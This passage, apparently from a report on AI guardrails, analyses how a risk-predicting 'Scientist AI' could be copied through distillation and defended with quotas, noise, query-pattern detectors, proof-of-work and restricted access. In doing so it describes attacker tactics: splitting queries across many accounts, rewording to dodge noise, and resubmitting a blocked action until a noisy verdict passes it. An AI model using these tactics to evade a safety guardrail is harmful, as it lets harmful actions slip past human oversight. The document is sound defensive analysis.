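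If the figures are right, each account had about 670 exchanges on average, which a busy customer could easily reach. At fifty questions a day each, 24,000 accounts could send 1.2 million a day, and would need 17 days to send the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used to copy a classifier of small pictures.

The campaigns collected long texts, which contain far more information than a consequence predictor's answers. By the counting bound, 16 million verdicts carry at most 16 million bits, and 16 million answers given as whole percentages carry at most about 107 million. Neither is enough to make an exact copy of an original with a billion bits of weights, though an approximate copy may need much less.

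*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists Anthropic's countermeasures, which include classifiers to detect suspicious traffic, "fingerprints" of how accounts behave, stricter account verification and sharing data with other AI companies. It is hard to judge how well they work, because an operator can count only the campaigns it notices.

Stricter verification makes each false account more expensive. Suppose the operator finds and closes a false account after 30 days on average, when it has sent 1,500 questions. The supplier then needs five accounts to collect 6,400 answers. If each account costs $5 to set up, the five add $25 to the price of the copy. If the operator accepts only registered companies, and a convincing fake company costs $2,000 to set up, they add $10,000.

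Quotas also burden honest customers, especially those who use the predictor as a guardrail. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day would use up fifty checks in about 15 minutes. The operator can't just refuse further checks, because the agent would then have to stop or act unchecked. Tight quotas therefore suit people who query the predictor directly. An agent's quota has to grow with its workload, so a copier who runs such an agent gets the larger quota too.

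An operator could also divide access between two endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends questions. The general endpoint would return only verdicts, while a separate one would return probabilities and explanations to customers whose identity and purpose the operator has checked. This keeps the most informative answers away from anonymous accounts, but small firms and independent researchers may have to wait for approval or fail to get it. Vetting also can't exclude everyone with bad intentions. The tape supplier, for example, could pass because it is a real company with a good reason to ask about tape.

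### Adding noise to the estimates

In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, copying took 20 to 100 times as many queries when the model's answers didn't include probabilities. Rounding the probabilities to two decimal places hindered copying much less. Operators can also make answers less informative by adding random noise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, propose adding noise only for accounts that the operator already suspects. An operator that bans suspicious accounts has to be careful not to ban honest customers, so it lets some copiers through. If it only makes the answers less accurate, it can act on weaker suspicions because mistakes harm honest customers less.

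Caliber works on a classifier's logits, the raw scores from which it calculates its probabilities. It adds an independent random number from a bell curve to each score. The same amount of noise can ruin one model's answers and hardly affect another's, so the method measures the noise against the typical gap between a model's two highest scores:

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and S is the median gap. As v increases, accuracy falls along a similar S-shaped curve for every type of model, and the operator can use the curve to find how much noise produces a chosen loss of accuracy. When the operator fitted the curve to each model, accuracy differed from the target by 0.6% to 1.4% on average across more than thirty combinations of models and datasets. Copies trained on the noisy scores generally got worse as the scores did.

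A copier can try to remove the noise by repeating each question and averaging the answers. Wang and colleagues prove that reducing the noise from v to a usable level v_use takes at least v/v_use queries for each input. Reducing it to a tenth for 6,400 inputs would take at least 64,000 queries, or three and a half years at fifty a day. The operator can also make repetition useless by deriving the noise from the question itself, so that the same question always gets the same answer. This would suit the Scientist AI, which is meant to answer identical questions identically. But the copier could reword the question, which is easy when questions are in ordinary language, and get new noise with almost the same underlying estimate.

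The proof covers only the recovery of individual answers, which a copier may not need. Suppose the operator adds noise to the answers of the small logistic regression that predicts shortages from the reorder point and the delivery time. Three answers are no longer enough to find its weights. But if the copier fits the weights to a thousand answers about different warehouses, the errors largely cancel, even though no question was repeated. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved a minimum number of queries for extraction under this kind of noise.

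Noise is more harmful in a guardrail than in most classifiers. Suppose a change has an 8% risk, the threshold is 5%, and the operator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the log-odds. The noisy estimate falls below the threshold about 16% of the time. If the noise is new each time, a supplier who submits the change ten times has an 82% chance of getting it through at least once, so the noise would give the supplier an easier attack than copying the predictor.

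The operator can avoid this by basing the verdict on the true estimate and adding noise only to the number it reports. The copier then still gets accurate verdicts, and honest users get false numbers. The noise also harms calibration, which is how closely reported risks match how often harm occurs. If a predictor is well calibrated, about three in a hundred actions rated at 3% turn out badly. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in the log-odds would often turn a true 1% into anything from 0.4% to 2.7%, so a customer comparing two plans could easily choose the riskier one. Noise that only raises estimates would avoid false reassurance, but it would exaggerate risks and could block harmless actions if the operator also used it for verdicts. For a predictor meant to warn people, withholding the number seems better than reporting a wrong one.

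### Answers that are bad for training

A language model's choice of words can also make it harder to copy, because a good answer can be worded in many ways. Anti-distillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes the original model favour words that are likely to mislead a model trained on them. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that this can also make the answers worse for ordinary users.

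One proposed method changes only the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words. Normally, two accounts that ask the same question get different answers. With this method, the operator groups questions by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each group. An account's third question about tape, for example, uses the same random numbers as every other account's third question about tape. Answers within one account still vary as usual, so a customer with a single account notices no difference. A copier with many accounts gets similar answers across them and so learns less.

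In the simplest case, the model takes no questions and just produces samples, and every account gets the same sequence. If K accounts each collect T samples, the copier has only T different samples instead of KT. The usual bound on the gap between a copy's performance on its training data and on new data then shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large.

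Diao and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming questions. The original model was a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, and the copies had 7 or 8 billion. Each question had ten wordings, and wordings in the same group shared random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping.

| Test | Copy based on | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on protected answers |
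|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The copies still kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement. Diao and colleagues note that a copier could do better by sending similar questions from a single account or rewording them so that they fall into different groups. They also recommend separate, unprotected access for honest organisations that use many accounts, such as research groups running large tests, because the method affects them too.

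Neither method can protect a probability given on its own. It contains no words to choose, and a predictor that gives identical answers to identical questions has no random numbers to share between accounts. A copier with 128 accounts would send a different question from each. But the methods could make it harder to learn from the written explanations that accompany a probability.

### What explanations reveal

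Some explanations make extraction much easier, as the gradients did in Milli and colleagues' experiment. Oksuz and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which a copy learned to reproduce the original's explanations as well as its answers. Learning the explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 9.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10's small pictures, but by only 1.25 points on handwritten digits.

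Slightly altering the explanations may not help. In another of Yan and colleagues' experiments, doing so changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. Ezzeddine and colleagues had more success with counterfactual explanations, such as "25 boxes would have passed". They generated these with differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of randomness to limit what an output reveals about any single record. Copies trained with these explanations agreed with the original only a little more than copies trained without counterfactuals.

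Other explanations give a copier almost nothing it couldn't work out alone. Magara and colleagues tested two common methods, SHAP and LIME, on classifiers of tabular data. Both rank the features that most influenced an answer, and LIME also gives a range of values for each feature. An earlier attack had used the rankings to decide which feature to vary next. When Magara and colleagues replaced SHAP's rankings with random choices, the copies' average agreement with the original hardly changed, and the same was true for LIME.

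LIME's ranges raised agreement by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points in one case. But a copier with similar data can calculate the ranges without asking the operator, because by default their limits are the quartiles of the data used to set up the explanations (the values that divide the data into four equal parts). In the cases where the ranges had clearly helped, ranges calculated by the copier worked about as well as the operator's. The operator's ranges had a clear advantage, of 5.4 points, only when the copier's data left out most of the classes. Hiding the ranges would therefore do little against a copier with good data, such as a supplier with years of order records.

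Explanations are central to the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say it should summarize its reasons, and that a person or another AI should be able to ask for a detailed justification of each argument, much as scientists question each other's results. These conversations are meant to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, but they would also give a copier far more information than the prediction alone.

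Little research covers copying from explanations of this kind. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature studies of attacks on text. But explanations could make copying easier. If one includes the fact that the tape manufacturer closes for three weeks in August, the copier learns from a single answer what it might otherwise have to infer from dozens of probabilities. The copy that lacked 10,000 facts needed at least 30,000 answers in whole per cents, but 5,000 explanations could be enough if each included two of the missing facts. Explanations can also undo other restrictions. For example, hiding the probability achieves little if the explanation describes the risk as "just above the limit".

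Removing explanations would make the guardrail less useful, since they seem to help agents find another way to do a task. As a compromise, the operator could give ordinary customers only general reasons and reserve detailed justifications for vetted customers and for the auditors who check the predictor. For example, "Deliveries are too slow for such a low reorder point" shows the warehouse what to fix but, unlike "25 boxes would have passed", doesn't reveal the threshold.

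### Recognising a copier by the questions

An operator can look for customers whose questions resemble an attack instead of making its answers less informative. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, monitors the sequence of questions and raises an alarm if their distribution differs from that of ordinary use. Someone searching for the original's threshold might ask about reorder points of 500, 250, 375 and then 312 boxes, which few real warehouse managers would do.

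Splitting the questions among many accounts makes such patterns harder to see. Oksuz and colleagues add that attacks based on counterfactuals may need so few questions that they look like normal use.

A copier can also avoid suspicious questions and send only ordinary ones, but these are less informative, so it needs more of them. For the linear separator with 1,000 features, at 1% disagreement, a detector could make a careful copier use about 15 times as many questions without ever catching it. Choosing questions helps less with complicated models, so the detector would matter less for them.

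False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose 10 of an operator's 10,000 customers are copiers, and a detector flags all 10, but also flags 5% of the honest customers, about 500 of them. Banning everyone flagged would do a lot of harm, and switching them to less informative answers would still inconvenience about 50 honest customers for every copier.

Operators can't expect a general guarantee from monitoring questions. In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) studied defences that use only the distribution of questions. He proved that if the original is a decision tree of moderate size, no efficient defence of this kind can stop every copier without interfering with honest users. The proof assumes that a well-known problem in cryptography is as hard as most experts believe. It uses attacks whose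 questions look random to any efficient observer but are informative to the person who made them. It doesn't show that someone could easily disguise an attack on a predictor that reads text.

Operators can also make customers do more computing when their questions look suspicious. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) proposes making the customer's computer solve a puzzle before it can read an answer. The puzzles get harder as the customer's questions reveal more about the original. In the paper's tests, this multiplied attackers' computing effort by up to 100 and ordinary users' by at most two. If each puzzle took a copier 100 seconds, 6,400 answers would take about a week on one computer. A quota of fifty questions a day would slow the copier much more, but the puzzles let honest customers ask as many questions as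 they need.

### Ten defences in one benchmark

Most defences look effective in the papers that introduce them, where the researchers choose the attack. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared ten of them under common conditions. The original in these tests was the language model Qwen2.5-72B, and each copy started from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 1,000 text answers. They tested most of the defences against three attacks:

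- SeqKD takes questions from a fixed collection, mostly real requests to chatbots, and trains the copy to reproduce the answers.
- QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and from the answers it receives.
- SODA uses the same questions as SeqKD, but trains the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own.

They tried three detectors on batches of 50 questions. The results differed sharply between the two attacks in the test:

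| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Honest batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT flagged all the generated questions and almost none of the ordinary ones, so a copier with a collection of realistic questions could probably avoid both. PRADA did badly against both attacks. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because there were only four honest batches. A detector could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 53%, at 95% confidence, if it flagged none of them.

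Three other defences change the original's answers to make them worse for training. One is Savani and colleagues' anti-distillation sampling. DOGe adjusts the final layer of the original, and Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. The table shows how each changed the copy's average accuracy on six tests, in percentage points:

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
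|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-distillation sampling | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The largest loss was 3.5 points, and two of the copies improved slightly. The effects may be small because there was little learning to prevent, so they don't show that the defences are weak. In a separate test without defences, using Llama models, SeqKD's copy scored 60.7% after 100 answers, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. The small model probably had most of these abilities before it saw any answers, and a defence can't remove them. A better test would measure knowledge that only the original has.

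The remaining four defences are meant to prove afterwards that someone made a copy. Three of them hide a statistical signal in the original's answers that a copy is meant to pick up, but the signal often disappeared in training. Radioactivity, one of the three, also detected a signal in a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻⁸, almost the same as for the copy trained on marked answers. An operator who relied on this test could therefore accuse an innocent company.

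The fourth, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions with the original's. The three copies agreed with the original on 25% to 47% of the questions, while an official smaller model from the same Qwen family, used as an uncopied control, agreed on 71%. Models can evidently resemble each other for reasons other than extraction.

Liu and colleagues also tried to erase the hidden signals by paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back before training. Both methods weakened Radioactivity's already weak signal in SeqKD copies. Removing a signal this way can also make the copy less accurate. Translation lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%, and paraphrasing lowered it to 56.1%.

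The results on detectors are the most relevant to an operator of a consequence predictor, because detectors depend only on the questions. The other defences mostly need long answers. To hide a signal in a list of verdicts, the operator would have to give some wrong verdicts on purpose. Proving afterwards that the predictor was copied also does little to stop a supplier who keeps the copy private and uses it only to choose what to submit.

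### Watching a predictor that has no memory

The Scientist AI can't do any of this monitoring itself, because it keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues list this lack of memory among their measures to stop the predictor from developing goals and acting on them, so the surrounding software has to keep the records. Diao and colleagues describe how a large service could do this at a manageable cost. The service converts each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, finds the nearest of many predefined groups, and stores a count for each group that an account has used. An operator could use these counts to notice an account that keeps asking about tiny variations of one change. The records should go only to the monitoring software, because adding them to the predictor's context would restore some of the memory that the designers removed.

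Detailed logs also have drawbacks. A company that has every action of its agents checked reveals a lot about its business to the operator, and a thief who steals the logs would get thousands of questions and answers to train a copy on. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping counts instead of full questions and deleting old records, but it would have less evidence when it investigates an account.

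Consistent answers also make copying easier, because copiers can combine answers from several accounts without worrying about contradictions and never need to repeat a question. But consistency lets honest customers check a verdict later and get the same result, and it prevents anyone from getting a blocked action through just by submitting it again.

### Keeping the predictor behind the guardrail

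An operator may not need to let customers query the predictor directly, and could instead use it only inside the guardrail. Customers would then propose actions through an agent and see which ones go ahead, which would give them at most one bit per action. If the predictor also uses information that customers can't see, such as a confidential delivery schedule, even an unlimited number of verdicts may not be enough to make a faithful copy.

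This restriction doesn't make the predictor less accurate, but it rules out many of the Scientist AI's intended uses. Bengio and colleagues want it to help researchers as well as to check agents, and researchers need probabilities and reasons. Independent experts would also find it harder to find the predictor's mistakes. Vetted access could again serve both groups. A supplier who runs an agent behind the guardrail can still collect verdicts, but only as fast as the operator lets the agent propose actions.

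Regular updates make old answers less useful. If the operator retrains the predictor every month, a copier with one account gets 1,500 answers from each version. But most answers will probably stay the same between versions, so the copier can keep using the old ones and use new queries to find what has changed. Large copiers can also react quickly. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

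Updates help most when they correct the mistakes a supplier is looking for. They can also introduce new mistakes, and a customer's action that passed last month may no longer pass. Lowering the miss rate is still valuable because, unlike the other restrictions, it protects against a supplier with a perfect copy, though not against the contractor.

### Releasing the predictor openly

All these restrictions depend on the operator keeping the predictor on its own computers. If the operator published the weights, anyone could query the predictor without quotas, noise or monitoring and calculate its gradients directly, so nobody would need to train a copy. If a guardrail used the same weights and settings, every harmful action that passed a supplier's own tests would also pass the guardrail. The operator could release a corrected version later, but it couldn't withdraw the old one from people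 who already had it.

An open release would also let companies check their agents without sending confidential plans to an outside operator, and let researchers everywhere look for the predictor's mistakes. An operator might keep some protection by publishing a general predictor and adding private rules, private data or further training to the version it uses as a guardrail. But the public version would be a very good starting point for a copy, and the supplier would need queries only to learn the differences. The public version might already be good enough for the contractor.

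Selling the predictor as a program could have almost the same effect as publishing it. LawZero's planned tool for existing commercial models, for example, could run on LawZero's computers or on those of the AI companies that use it. If it ran on the companies' computers, the weights would stay secret only if every company kept them secure, and LawZero could no longer enforce limits on questions by itself.
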